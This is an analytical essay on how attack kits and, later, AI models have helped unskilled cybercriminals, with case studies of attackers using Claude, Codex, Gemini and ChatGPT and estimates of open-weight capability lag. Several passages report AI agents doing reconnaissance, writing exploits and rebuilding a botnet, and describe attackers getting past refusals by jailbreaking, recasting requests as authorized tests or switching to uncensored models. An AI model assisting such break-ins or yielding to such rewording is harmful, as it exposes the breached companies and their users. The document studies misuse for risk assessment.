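Some kits carried out attacks directly instead of producing malware. In 1994 Koceilah Rekouche, a 17-year-old in Pittsburgh, released AOHell, a Windows program for abusing America Online (AOL), then a popular way of getting online. Users could open accounts with invented card details. The accounts lasted until AOL tried to collect the first bill. Users could also knock other people offline or fill their inboxes. In the manual, Rekouche said he was angry with AOL for closing hackers' chat rooms while leaving paedophiles' rooms open. He also said he wanted "20,000+ idiots" using his program to annoy everyone.

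In January 1995, AOHell's creator added a tool that sent AOL users messages posing as company staff and asking for their passwords and card numbers. *Early Phishing* (Rekouche, 2011) describes this as the first automated phishing tool available to the public, and says that the word "phishing" comes from AOHell. Amateurs used the tool and its numerous imitators in many attacks. By the end of the decade phishing had spread beyond AOL, and professional criminals eventually took it up.

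Virus scanners were little help against AOHell because its users relied on deceiving people. AOHell depended on AOL's software and stopped working with versions after 2.5, but people kept using the same trick because it didn't require any particular program.

### Kits with customer support

People tried to sell virus kits before there was much of a market. Fuhs describes GENVIR, a French program that let users choose all the features of their virus but built it only after they paid 120 francs. He didn't know whether anyone had paid. By 2006 kits had buyers, because hijacked computers had become worth money.

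The new products were exploit kits, packaged sets of exploits that attack visitors to a web page. In March 2006 Sophos reported that WebAttacker, apparently the work of Russian programmers, was on sale for about $15 with technical support. MPack, also Russian, followed in December at $500 to $1,000. Its developers released a new version roughly every month and sold extra exploits for $50 to $150 each, depending on how serious the flaw was. For a further fee, they would disguise a customer's files to evade antivirus software. By one estimate, customers used MPack to infect up to 160,000 PCs with software that recorded keystrokes.

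By 2010 there were more than a dozen rival exploit kits. Virus Bulletin's *Exploit kit explosion part one* (2010) describes login pages in Russian and English, where customers could log in to see statistics on the machines they had infected. Customers could use these statistics to change what wasn't working, while VCL users had no such way of knowing whether a virus had worked.

Grier, Ballard and colleagues measured this trade in spring 2012 (*Manufacturing Compromise*, 2012). They started with 77,000 web addresses that Google had found attacking visitors. They ran the malware from these and other attack sites on isolated virtual machines, grouped it by behaviour and worked out which exploit kits had delivered it. The Blackhole kit accounted for 29 per cent of the addresses. Attacks of this kind were spreading at least 32 families of malware, including programs that stole bank details and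 fake antivirus software that demanded payment.

In a typical attack, someone visited an ordinary website that criminals had hacked, and the site silently redirected the browser to a server running the kit. The kit checked which software the visitor had and tried a matching exploit. If the exploit worked, the kit installed whatever malware the customer had chosen. Screenshots of Blackhole's control panel showed success rates of 9 to 14 per cent.

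Blackhole's customers could rent a server with the kit installed for $50 an hour to $500 a month. The rent included support, web addresses and new exploits. Customers had to supply only malware and victims, and they could buy the victims as well. One service paid website owners between $0.80 and $3 per thousand visitors and sent the visitors to Blackhole. If the success rates in the screenshots held for that traffic, Blackhole would have infected about 90 to 140 computers per thousand visitors.

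However, the kits rarely contained anything new. Jones (2012) found that the Java flaws Blackhole used had already been patched when they were added to the kit. Its developers sold convenience more than new exploits, and that was evidently enough for buyers. The trade also did not depend on any one kit, and Grier and colleagues expected others to fill the gap if one disappeared.

### Floor and ceiling

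Tools can raise the floor, by letting beginners do more than before, or raise the ceiling, by letting the most capable attackers do more. A higher floor mostly adds attackers and attempts, while a higher ceiling mostly affects how often attempts succeed and how much each success harms the victim.

VCL let beginners make viruses, but only bad ones, so it was no use to anyone who could already write a good one. A few months earlier, a Bulgarian virus writer known as Dark Avenger had released the Mutation Engine, which could disguise an existing virus in billions of different forms. Users had to be able to program to attach it to a virus, so it helped competent writers do something that most of them couldn't have done before. It didn't defeat scanners for long. Virus Bulletin's technical editor generated more than a million samples overnight, and his scanner caught them all.

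The best evidence about the ceiling comes from Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero (2018), in *The MalSource Dataset*, who collected the source code of 456 pieces of malware from 1975 to 2016. They estimated the cost of building each one with a standard formula from software engineering:

effort in person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines of code)^1.05

The formula gives an estimate of a little over one person-month for a 500-line virus, which is about what most samples from the 1990s needed. Zeus, a program that appeared in 2007 and stole bank details, had 61,752 lines. The estimate for Zeus is about 182 person-months, or 15 years of work for one programmer. A few later samples needed even more.

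Calleja and colleagues describe the growth as nearly tenfold per decade, but their fitted rate of 11 per cent a year comes to slightly less than threefold. The higher figure seems to fit the largest programs, and the lower one the collection as a whole. Either way, the most elaborate malware came to take much more work to build. The true maximum was probably higher than the collection shows, because the code of the most sophisticated attacks rarely becomes public.

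The formula also counts every line as newly written, although malware writers copy a great deal. The worm Cairuh shares a block of 22,709 lines with another program in the collection. The formula would estimate that block at more than five years' work, but copying it takes seconds. People who copy code also copy its mistakes. *MASCOT* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) examined the 20 programs that had reused the most code from Mydoom, a worm from 2004, and found that 13 of them contained a particular programming error that occurs in only 7 per cent of comparable malware.

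Li and colleagues gathered 6,032 malware programs from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, with dates up to February 2025. The programs averaged 5,721 lines, compared with 6,567 in the older collection, and took an estimated 17 person-months to write, compared with about 19. These lower averages don't mean that the largest malware projects shrank, because people who publish malware on GitHub are a different group from those whose code leaks, and many now write in languages such as Python, which need fewer lines for the same job. They do suggest that people kept making small malware that took little effort, alongside malware that took much more.

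Neither collection measures how much time or money a beginner needed. The kits are better evidence, since VCL took a few minutes, De Wit needed part of a Sunday, and WebAttacker cost $15. Beginners continued to need little time or money while the best malware took more and more work to build, and these trends are connected. Each buyer of Zeus benefited from about 15 person-years of programming, which the developer could afford because there were many buyers. Once professionals sell or rent out their tools, beginners' capabilities can grow almost as fast as experts'. A beginner using VCL in 1992 was far behind the best virus writers, but one who rented Blackhole in 2012 was using the same exploits as established criminals.

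### How far an AI model resembles a kit

An open-weight model, like a kit, lets people use expertise they don't have. But like VCL's users, people who can't read code can't easily tell whether the code they get is any good. A model can try to find a fault if the user reports it, but the user has to notice it first.

The biggest difference is still that a model has no fixed menu. But the menu also guided De Wit, because it listed what a worm could do and included only combinations that somebody had thought about. A beginner using a model has to decide what to ask for, and can get suggestions from it, but those may be untested.

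Defenders also lose the advantage they had when malware shared code. A prototype described in iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* produces different attack code each time it runs, even from identical instructions. Dark Angel tried to do something similar with G2, but he had to write every variation himself.

Open-weight models lack much of what the commercial kits provided. MPack's customers paid for a stream of new exploits, while a downloaded model has no information about flaws found after its training unless it can look them up or discover them itself. Blackhole's rent also covered a working server and web addresses, which don't come with model weights. The addresses had to be replaced constantly because the typical attack site lasted only two and a half hours. An AI agent might do much of the setup, but somebody still has to pay for the servers and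 find the victims. A beginner who is already paying criminals for those may find it simpler to rent the whole attack.

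## What AI models add for an unskilled attacker

Amateurs already had quite a lot to work with before AI models. A beginner who can copy a free script or rent a working attack gains little from a model that writes a worse one. The useful measure is therefore uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a task with a tool than with what they had before.

Researchers who read criminals' conversations found that AI models gave beginners little help, and an experiment with novices found a modest benefit. But investigators who recovered attackers' logs have described people with poor skills breaking into one company after another.

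### Three years of forum posts

Hughes and colleagues used CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They searched it for words such as "GPT," "Claude" and "vibe coding," which means asking a model for a program in plain language without thinking much about how the result works. They kept the 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. Two of the researchers read about 3,200 of these threads closely, and one read more than 20,000 further discussions.

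The study also used a small open-weight model to sort all the threads, for instance by whether AI had helped someone get past an obstacle. The model was reasonably good at finding threads about AI coding but put almost all of them in the wrong category. The study therefore has no count of the beginners AI helped, and its conclusions depend on how the two readers interpreted the posts.

The researchers concluded that beginners got little from AI coding tools that they couldn't get from ready-made scripts. Other people have already used those scripts, so they more or less work, while a model's code may not. Forum members pointed out that a non-programmer won't know which part has broken or what to ask the model to fix. People who could already program found the tools useful, mainly for ordinary tasks that they would once have looked up, and often in their legitimate jobs. When one member posted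 instructions for disguising malware with a model's help, another replied that a threat analyst would be delighted, because he could do his day's work in an hour.

Posts like these are a rough guide to uplift, since people judge their own productivity badly. Hughes and colleagues cite a trial from early 2025 in which software developers expected AI tools to help but took 19 per cent longer with them. Posts on a criminal forum could easily err the other way and understate how much the tools help. But anyone with a method that turned beginners into hackers could have won admiration for it, and probably sold it, and the researchers found hardly any such methods on offer.

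### WormGPT and its imitators

Some sellers offered a shortcut in the form of "dark AI", chatbots that they advertised as having no safeguards and often claimed to have retrained on hacking material. The press and security companies gave these products a great deal of attention, and WormGPT was one of the best known.

On the forums, most posts about dark AI were requests for free access or speculation about the future of hacking. Fewer than 25 threads at any one time mentioned WormGPT. Users complained that the products produced nothing usable unless the customer already knew what to do. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of a beginner succeeding with one of these products.

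The self-described developers of one of these chatbots eventually withdrew it and admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT." They had used GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight model that anyone could download. Lin and colleagues, cited by Hughes and colleagues, examined 212 similar services in 2023 and traced them to only eight underlying services. Dark AI was thus an early trial of open-weight models by criminals, and it probably failed because the models weren't good enough.

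From early 2024, forum members talked less about dark AI and more about jailbreaking, which means getting a mainstream model to ignore its safeguards. By the end of that year, they complained that a jailbreak usually worked for a week at most. Some turned to downloaded models, where a jailbreak keeps working because the developer can't update the user's copy. But those models were slower, needed a lot of computing power and produced much worse results.

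### Everyone starts using Claude

Hughes and colleagues later extended their sample to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads. From January 2026, programmers in the software industry took up AI coding tools in large numbers, and so did forum members, who mostly used Anthropic's closed model, Claude. They used it mainly to write the ordinary software that any business needs, legal or not. Newcomers kept complaining that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Others announced a finished project and then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

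This is close to vibercrime, the milder of the study's two scenarios, in which the economics of crime hardly change. Even so, the researchers didn't clearly see crime start to require less skill, which is supposed to be the first step of vibercrime. They saw only "glimmers" of the stand-alone complex, in which one person's software does the work of a gang. These came from people who run many fake accounts and spam websites for advertising money and had automated much of that work before chatbots existed.

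This evidence misses people who succeed quietly and people who never join a forum. CrimeBB covers forums that anyone can join, so it misses closed groups, and some of the conversation may have moved to Discord and Telegram. Hughes and colleagues reply that real gains would have produced a trade in tools and tutorials, as earlier innovations did. That is a good argument about methods people can sell, but a weaker one about a beginner who breaks into something with a model's help, because that person has nothing to sell and no more questions to ask on a forum. As models get better at helping beginners, fewer beginners will need a forum.

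### An experiment with 38 novices

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a 2026 workshop paper by Che, Poveda and colleagues, measured uplift directly. The researchers devised eight attack tasks that a script kiddie might realistically try and split each into steps that looked harmless on their own. Experts checked that the steps were feasible. The researchers then gave the steps to ten models from mid-2025. The models rarely refused, even though they identified the safety concerns in a separate test. Most wrote complete, working code, and the most usable code came from three closed models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini.

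Next, 38 novices made 101 attempts at the tasks, some with AI-written code and some with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.16 to 1.71, so the true benefit could be very small or nearly two steps. The code group also did better on seven of the eight tasks.

In a second analysis, which combined the results task by task, a randomly chosen participant with the code had an estimated 59 per cent chance of beating one without it, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The interval ran from 46 to 72 per cent, so the result is consistent with the code making no difference. Che and colleagues attribute this to the small number of tasks, which is plausible.

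The weakest participants gained the most. Among people who completed tasks both with and without AI help, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47 per cent of the gap between themselves and the top performers. This is worrying because they are the participants who most resemble script kiddies. But some of the improvement may be due to chance, since someone who does unusually badly on one task will probably do better on another, with or without help.

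The experiment may also overstate what a novice would get from the same models, because the researchers had done the planning. They had chosen the attack, divided it into steps and made sure that each step was possible. Forum members thought that beginners lacked the knowledge of what to ask for. On the other hand, the experiment tested code that models had written, whereas an agent would have run the code, read the error message and tried again. Agents did most of the work in the cases that have caused alarm.

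### Fourteen companies and a CV

The best-documented amateur is a young man in Addis Ababa. He had broken into a server and was attacking other computers from it when its owner noticed, copied his working directory and gave it to malware analysts. The directory contained logs of more than 1,000 sessions with two programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex. Both are closed models, and both were at least a generation old when the analysts published in June 2026.

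Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes how the attacker breached at least 14 companies. He would type something as vague as "recon this" and leave the rest to Claude, which looked for exposed services and likely flaws, wrote exploits, checked that they worked and collected the data. Claude raised only nine policy violations across the sessions, and Codex raised one. Most came when he asked how to make money from what he had stolen, and he usually got an answer after rewording the request as part of an authorized security test.

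*Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) reports that the hacker tried and failed to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency. The logs contain no evidence that he made any money. He also asked Claude to edit his CV, which gave the analysts his full name, education and LinkedIn profile.

The attacker was probably a careless beginner with some practice, and Claude supplied nearly all the technical work that the logs record. The vague prompts, typos and bad grammar that Kashif points to are not strong evidence of low skill, because experts can also delegate with vague prompts, and spelling isn't a hacking skill. The CV is better evidence, since an experienced criminal would hardly have edited it on a hacked server. But he did know how to run attacks from other people's servers. Instead of buying or installing Claude himself, he used a copy that had belonged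 to a web developer whose server an intruder had broken into on 2 February 2026, and he kept other stolen copies in archives.

### A botnet run in plain Russian

Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* describes a smaller operation. The security company analysed 200 session logs from March and April 2026, in which a Russian-speaking man who called himself bandcampro used Gemini CLI to control eight computers in a dental clinic. Gemini CLI is Google's open-source command-line agent, but the Gemini model behind it is closed.

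Bandcampro asked the agent in Russian which machines were online or what interesting files one of them had, and the agent found out. He never typed commands into the botnet's controls himself. When security software began blocking his connections, he told the agent to move the botnet to a new server. It had the server running within six minutes and fixed several errors without his help. However, none of the clinic's computers had reconnected when he came back from a break. The agent eventually found the cause and told him to shut down the old server, and everything was working again two hours and forty minutes after he had started. Over the month, he wrote 11 per cent of the text in the logs and the agent wrote the rest.

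He already had a working botnet before the move. Trend Micro noted in an earlier report that he used off-the-shelf malware and was probably after cryptocurrency. VPNCentral's *Jailbroken Gemini helped a solo fraudster* lists the results of his wider five-year campaign as 29 administrator accounts on WordPress sites, one company and one emptied cryptocurrency wallet.

Trend Micro estimates that an experienced developer could have written the botnet's code within a day. The agent therefore gave the attacker about a day's worth of skilled work, plus technical help on demand, which is a lot for a man who couldn't do that work himself. When he asked for a program that would spread through a network by itself, the agent refused and he gave up on the idea. His attempt to break into a company with stolen passwords also failed, because the conversation became too long for the model to follow.

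The agent had stored everything it needed to rebuild the operation in three text files, four printed pages in total. Trend Micro worries that criminals will share such files. The files would be a sort of construction kit, but unlike VCL, which contained its own code, they need a capable model that will follow them. The next user would also have to find computers to infect.

### Two arrests in Japan

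In July 2026 Japanese media reported the arrests of two teenagers in separate cases involving ChatGPT. According to The Tokyo Reporter's *Saitama boy, 15, used ChatGPT to hack Bandai anime streaming site* (2026), police accuse a high-school student of using the chatbot to attack Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service. Tuoi Tre News' *Japanese boy arrested for booting users off streaming service* (2026) reports that he allegedly exploited a flaw in the system to cancel the subscriptions of about 46,800 accounts. The Tokyo Reporter's *Tokyo teen accused of using ChatGPT in cyberattack* (2026) reports that police allege the other suspect, an 18-year-old company employee, had a role in an attack on the app of Kaikatsu Club, an internet cafe chain, that compromised 7.24 million users.

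These cases are poor evidence of uplift, although the suspects' ages and the number of people affected make them alarming. Many teenagers who can already program use ChatGPT, and a 15-year-old may have been programming for years. Rich Skrenta wrote Elk Cloner in high school without help from AI.

### Criminals who can't program

Cisco's security research group, Talos, collected prompt logs that attackers had accidentally left exposed online. Its *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, examines the logs case by case and rates many of the attackers' skills. Several attackers knew their line of crime fairly well but were poor programmers.

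One attacker ran a bulk-email operation. He understood how email providers judge and limit senders, but left almost all the programming to the model, with instructions such as "u do it." The resulting system constantly had faults, many of which the model had introduced. He noticed a problem when a report showed that all 2,050 messages sent had been delivered, because he knew enough about email to find that implausible. Another attacker, a French speaker, used a model to turn published research on a known flaw into a system for stealing passwords and access keys. The system had a list of 9,180 possible targets, and he seems to have collected data from 54 of them.

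People who lacked both kinds of skill did worse. One appeared to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions and wanted software to launch denial-of-service attacks with them. The model wrote it, apparently treating the request as a test of his own network. When the software went wrong, he couldn't fix it, and by then the model was treating his requests as suspicious and kept refusing to help. Another novice told a model to find any serious flaws in a company's systems, without further direction, and became frustrated with the results. Talos concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they get out of AI, and the forum members had been telling each other the same thing.

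Some attacks need very little skill. *AI-Assisted Threat Actor Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices in 55 Countries* (2026), a report from Amazon's security team, describes an unsophisticated Russian speaker who used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate devices, which companies use to protect their networks, in under six weeks. Amazon didn't see him exploit any flaws in the devices. Their controls were open to the internet, with weak passwords and no two-factor authentication. A script kiddie could have broken into any one of them years ago, so the AI mostly helped by letting one person attack so many.

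In an attack that investigators named JadePuffer, AI agents carried out most of a ransomware operation, including the negotiation with the victim. A member of Sysdig, the security company that uncovered the attack, told Axios that somebody with no ransomware skills could potentially do the same (*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*). Another Sysdig researcher, quoted by the security training organisation SANS, said that a human still chose the victim, set up the servers and pointed the agents at the target. The model may also have made up the address for the ransom payment, a mistake that any experienced extortionist would have caught.

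### Why the findings conflict

Models improved quickly over this period, which probably explains part of the conflict in the evidence, but not all of it. Che and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and most of the forum sample dates from before 2026, while nearly all the striking cases come from 2026. But the forum extension covers the same months as the attacks from Addis Ababa and the dental clinic's botnet, and newcomers were still complaining then. At least one striking case also came earlier. In August 2025, Anthropic described an extortionist who had used Claude Code to scan thousands of companies' remote-access systems for weaknesses.

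Selection explains more, because companies and journalists write up the cases that stand out. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) argues that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, but also says that the cases it describes "aren't typical misuse." Nobody knows how many people tried something similar and failed. Suppose that 10,000 beginners used an AI agent to attempt a break-in and one in a hundred succeeded. Investigators would have 100 successful amateurs to write about, and 9,900 others would have failures to complain about on forums. The reports and the complaints would both be accurate, and the 100 successful attackers would still be a serious problem for their victims.

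Selection bias can also make attackers look less skilled than they usually are. OALABS and Talos could study these people only because the attackers had left their logs exposed. More careful attackers, who may well be more capable, are missing from the collection.

Whether the model is used as a chat assistant or an agent probably matters most. Until the end of 2025, most forum members who wrote about coding were using models as assistants, copying code from a chat window and running it themselves. Their main complaint was that a beginner can't tell what has gone wrong. An agent receives the error message directly and can try again, which is how bandcampro got his new server working without debugging it himself. This removes much of the difficulty, but some mistakes produce no error message, such as the suspicious delivery figures or a made-up payment address, and a person who doesn't know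 the business won't notice them either.

If that is right, the forum study and the novice experiment mostly measured a kind of help that is going out of use, and their low estimates shouldn't reassure anyone about agents. The forum extension is the main evidence against this view, because agents were widely available by then. But Hughes and colleagues found members using agents mostly for routine administration, with few signs of anyone using them to break into systems, so the forums have not yet provided much of a test.

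The two sides also measure success differently. Forum members mostly want an income, and the man in Addis Ababa may have earned nothing. Measured by break-ins, he succeeded 14 times, and the companies whose data he took were harmed whether or not he made money. An agent can make an amateur much better at breaking into computers without making him any better at earning money from it.

### Open or closed

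The table lists the attackers in this section who were or may have been amateurs, if some information about the model is available. It leaves out JadePuffer because both the model and the attacker's skill are unclear.

| Attacker | Background | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man in Addis Ababa | Careless, with some practice | Claude and GPT-5.2-Codex (closed) | At least 14 companies breached, no known profit |
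| Bandcampro | Experienced fraudster, did no coding himself | Gemini (closed) | Botnet of eight computers, among other crimes |
| Suspect in the Bandai Channel case | High-school student, 15 | ChatGPT (closed) | About 46,800 subscriptions cancelled |
| Suspect in the Kaikatsu Club case | Company employee, 18 | ChatGPT (closed) | 7.24 million users affected |
| FortiGate attacker | Unsophisticated | Commercial AI services | More than 600 devices breached |
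| Owner of the television botnet | Little understanding of programming | Unnamed model that resisted | Attack software that he couldn't repair |
| Spanish speaker in the Talos logs | Skill unclear | A model that refused, then an "uncensored" one | Data on more than 1,300 users stolen |

Four of the seven used closed models, and two more probably did, though their services or models are harder to classify. Only the Spanish speaker is likely to have used an open-weight model, since uncensored models are usually modified versions of those. None of the seven is a clear case of open-weight use.

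Part of this imbalance comes from where investigators look. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Talos recovered its logs from computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, which people mostly use with closed models. Anthropic can monitor its own customers, but nobody can do the same for people who run a model at home. Still, attackers seem to prefer closed models. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, told Axios that open models still take a lot of expertise and computing power to run. The forum members who tried downloaded models in 2024 and 2025 had the same complaints.

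Attackers also had little reason to leave closed models if they could easily get past the safeguards. Hughes and colleagues think safeguards do some good, because forum members found it so hard to keep a jailbreak working. But Talos and OALABS found attackers getting past safeguards with little effort. The findings may differ because the attackers made different kinds of requests. Openly asking for malware tends to trigger the safeguards, but a request to test a server for weaknesses looks much the same whether or not the server's owner has agreed to it. OALABS doubts that people, let alone models, can always tell authorized tests from unauthorized ones, and argues against stricter refusals because they would hinder legitimate testers.

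A closed model's developer can also shut down an account, but this works less well when the account is stolen. The man in Addis Ababa was using a web developer's copy of Claude. Anthropic describes a criminal who spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with an access key stolen from a victim. These attackers got some of the anonymity of an open-weight model while using a better model.

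That advantage in quality may not last. The analysts at OALABS think a less restricted model such as Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, could probably have done the same work. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argues that by June 2026 the man could easily have got the same automation from Qwen 3.6 running on his own hardware. Uren cites an independent evaluation that compared Kimi 2.5 with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the closed models in the Addis Ababa case. Kimi came out about two months after Opus 4.5 and was competitive on structured security tasks, but it was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Claude did a lot of that work for the man, so he might have breached fewer companies with Kimi 2.5, though later open-weight models are closer to the closed models he used.

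The Spanish speaker's experience suggests that stricter closed models would lead more attackers to switch to uncensored ones. He had built an agent to look for flaws in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram, and spent a long time trying to persuade the first model to cooperate. After he switched to the uncensored model, the work went quickly. The agent copied one app's database, including several hundred records of cryptocurrency wallets, and prepared a withdrawal. An attacker who can already get a closed model to help has little reason to switch, but he has a reason whenever he can't get past a refusal.

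## What happens once a tool cannot be recalled

Malware writers lost control of copies of their code long before anyone published model weights. Two of the best-documented cases are Mirai, whose author posted the source code on purpose, and Zeus, whose source code leaked.

### Mirai

Paras Jha, a student at Rutgers University in New Jersey, and Josiah White ran a small company that protected Minecraft servers from denial-of-service attacks. A popular server could earn its owner a lot of money, and knocking it offline drove its players to other servers, so both attacks and protection could be profitable. In 2016 they and Dalton Norman, all about 20, built Mirai, a worm that hijacked home routers, security cameras and other household devices and used them to flood targets with traffic. It got in by trying 64 well-known combinations of username and password that manufacturers had set and owners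 had never changed.

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al., 2017) tracks Mirai over seven months. According to eSecurity Planet's summary of its measurements, *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*, Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and then levelled off at between 200,000 and 300,000. In September its makers attacked OVH, a French hosting company with Minecraft customers, and Krebs on Security, journalist Brian Krebs's blog. Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* gives a peak of 623 gigabits per second for the attack on Krebs, which forced the company protecting his site to drop him. The largest publicly recorded attack before Mirai had reached about 400 gigabits per second.

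On 30 September 2016 Jha, calling himself Anna-senpai, posted the source code on a hacking forum and announced his retirement. He seems to have been covering his tracks, since finding the code on his computer would prove less once many people had it.

Other people soon set up their own Mirai botnets. The researchers identified 33 sets of control servers that did not overlap, though Bursztein thinks some had the same operators. Booter services ran at least some of the largest botnets. Mirai shut other malware out of any device it took over, so these groups competed for the same cameras and routers, and very few built a botnet big enough to take down a major website.

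The best-known Mirai outage happened on 21 October 2016, when one of the botnets attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites. Many people lost access to Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. The botnet's other targets were all related to gaming, so researchers concluded that the famous websites were collateral damage. The US Justice Department largely confirmed this in 2020, when it announced that someone who had been a minor at the time of the attack had pleaded guilty. That person and some associates had been trying to knock Sony's PlayStation Network offline. Amateurs with borrowed code can therefore cause some of the most damaging incidents, as the Anna Kournikova worm had already suggested.

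A professional made the most important improvement to the code. Daniel Kaye, a 29-year-old Briton who sold hacking services, added an exploit for a flaw in home routers. In November his version knocked 900,000 of Deutsche Telekom's routers offline. The outage was an accident, much like the damage from the Morris worm, since Kaye had wanted to control the routers quietly and use them in attacks. An internet provider in Liberia had paid him $10,000 to attack its competitors, and one of them, Lonestar Cell, suffered 616 attacks.

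The number of infected devices peaked at 600,000 at the end of November, probably in part because of Kaye's exploit. By the end of February 2017 it had fallen to about 100,000, fewer than the original botnet alone had controlled before the code was released. More attackers led to more hijacked devices only briefly, although the Dyn attack and the attacks on Lonestar also took place in those months.

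Krebs named Jha as the probable author in January 2017, and the three creators pleaded guilty that December. After they helped the FBI with other cases, a court gave each of them five years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service. None of this affected the copies of the code, and in October 2025 Krebs reported on Aisuru, a botnet partly based on what Jha had posted nine years earlier. Aisuru had just produced an attack of nearly 30,000 gigabits per second, almost 50 times the size of the one that hit Krebs's site.

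### Zeus

The source code of Zeus, a program that stole bank details, leaked in May 2011, and anyone could then build on it. Its author had announced his retirement some months earlier and handed the code to a competitor.

One of the first new products, Ice IX, was largely Zeus under another name. Citadel, which followed within a year, was much better. Its sellers fixed bugs and let customers propose and vote on new features. The US Justice Department later estimated that Citadel had infected about 11 million computers and caused more than $500 million in losses. Meanwhile the original author, whom US prosecutors named as Evgeniy Bogachev, was still active and kept a new version, Gameover Zeus, for himself and a few partners. The FBI put its losses at more than $100 million. Both loss figures are rough, but they suggest that a descendant of the leaked code did at least as much harm as the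 version the original author kept private.

Other criminals kept reusing the code. Zloader, a later descendant, disappeared after Microsoft acted against it in 2022, but development resumed in 2023, twelve years after the leak.

### Tools that defenders publish

Security researchers also publish attack tools deliberately, so that companies can test their own networks. *Advanced Pasta Threat* (Litvak, 2020) collected 129 such tools and searched for signs of them in malware samples and published investigations. Their users ranged from ordinary criminals to government hackers. The popular ones included programs for controlling a computer remotely and for moving from one machine to the next inside a network.

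The case for publishing is that defenders can't prepare for an attack they have never seen, and that serious attackers will write the tool anyway. Both sides can cite Mimikatz, a program that extracts passwords from Windows. The French programmer Benjamin Delpy released it in 2011 to show that Windows stored passwords unsafely, after Microsoft had played down the problem. Microsoft eventually changed Windows, and security teams have used Mimikatz in tests ever since. Criminals have used it too, and in 2017 Russian military hackers built it into NotPetya, a worm that the White House blamed for some $10 billion in damage. Those hackers could surely have written a substitute, but many of the criminals in Litvak's collection probably couldn't, or wouldn't have bothered.

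Litvak also noticed that attackers rarely used tools that required deep understanding, however powerful they were. He suggested that researchers make their tools harder to use and leave distinctive marks in the code so that scanners can recognize it. Making tools harder to use may no longer work, because an AI agent can read the documentation, run the tool and deal with the errors. Powerful tools that amateurs have ignored for years could therefore become useful to them without anyone publishing anything new.

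### From old code to new models

Many people copied Mirai, Zeus and Mimikatz, but few improved them. Most copiers changed a name or a list of targets. The important improvements came from people who could program well and expected to be paid. All three tools were still in use about a decade or more later.

Open-weight models have a similar history so far. Copies are everywhere, and most modified versions, including the many variants of image models, make fairly small changes. But the models don't stay useful for as long. Mirai's descendants kept working because people kept buying badly protected cameras, whereas hardly anyone would now choose GPT-J, the model behind WormGPT, when much better models are free. Mirai's users also had to wait for somebody like Kaye to improve it, while attackers who use open-weight models get a major upgrade every few months from companies that have thousands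 of chips and aren't trying to help criminals.

Each release is permanent, so the abilities that anyone can download only increase. How soon they reach a given level depends on the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching that level and an open-weight model matching it.

### Measuring the lag

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones to estimate the gap. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding or exploiting a flaw. Of these tasks, 18 needed only a technical background, while eight would normally require someone with more than ten years' experience.

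GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The institute also tested models on The Last Ones, a cyber range, or simulated network for practising attacks. It has about 20 computers, and breaking through it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker closed model that was seven months older. Combining the two kinds of test gives GLM-5.2 a lag of 4 to 7 months behind closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

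The man in Addis Ababa who broke into 14 companies used Opus 4.5 for most of the work. So by June 2026, anyone could download a model roughly as good as Opus 4.5 at attacking a network, at least in this simulation.

Other groups have used different tests. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry), which the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026, uses an index of performance on hacking tasks. It puts GLM-5.3, GLM-5.2's successor, 6 to 7 months behind. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a lag of 5.7 months, based on a Lyptus Research study of 291 tasks.

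Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, describe a shorter interval. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help, and GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind about five months later. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, and sells the safeguarded alternative, but their estimate of the interval is close to everyone else's.

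In December, AISI reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well on three new ranges as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Moonshot released its model in October and the weights in November, so it lagged Claude Mythos 5 by four or five months.

| Source | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, tests in 2025 | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
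| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Open models in general | 5.7 months |
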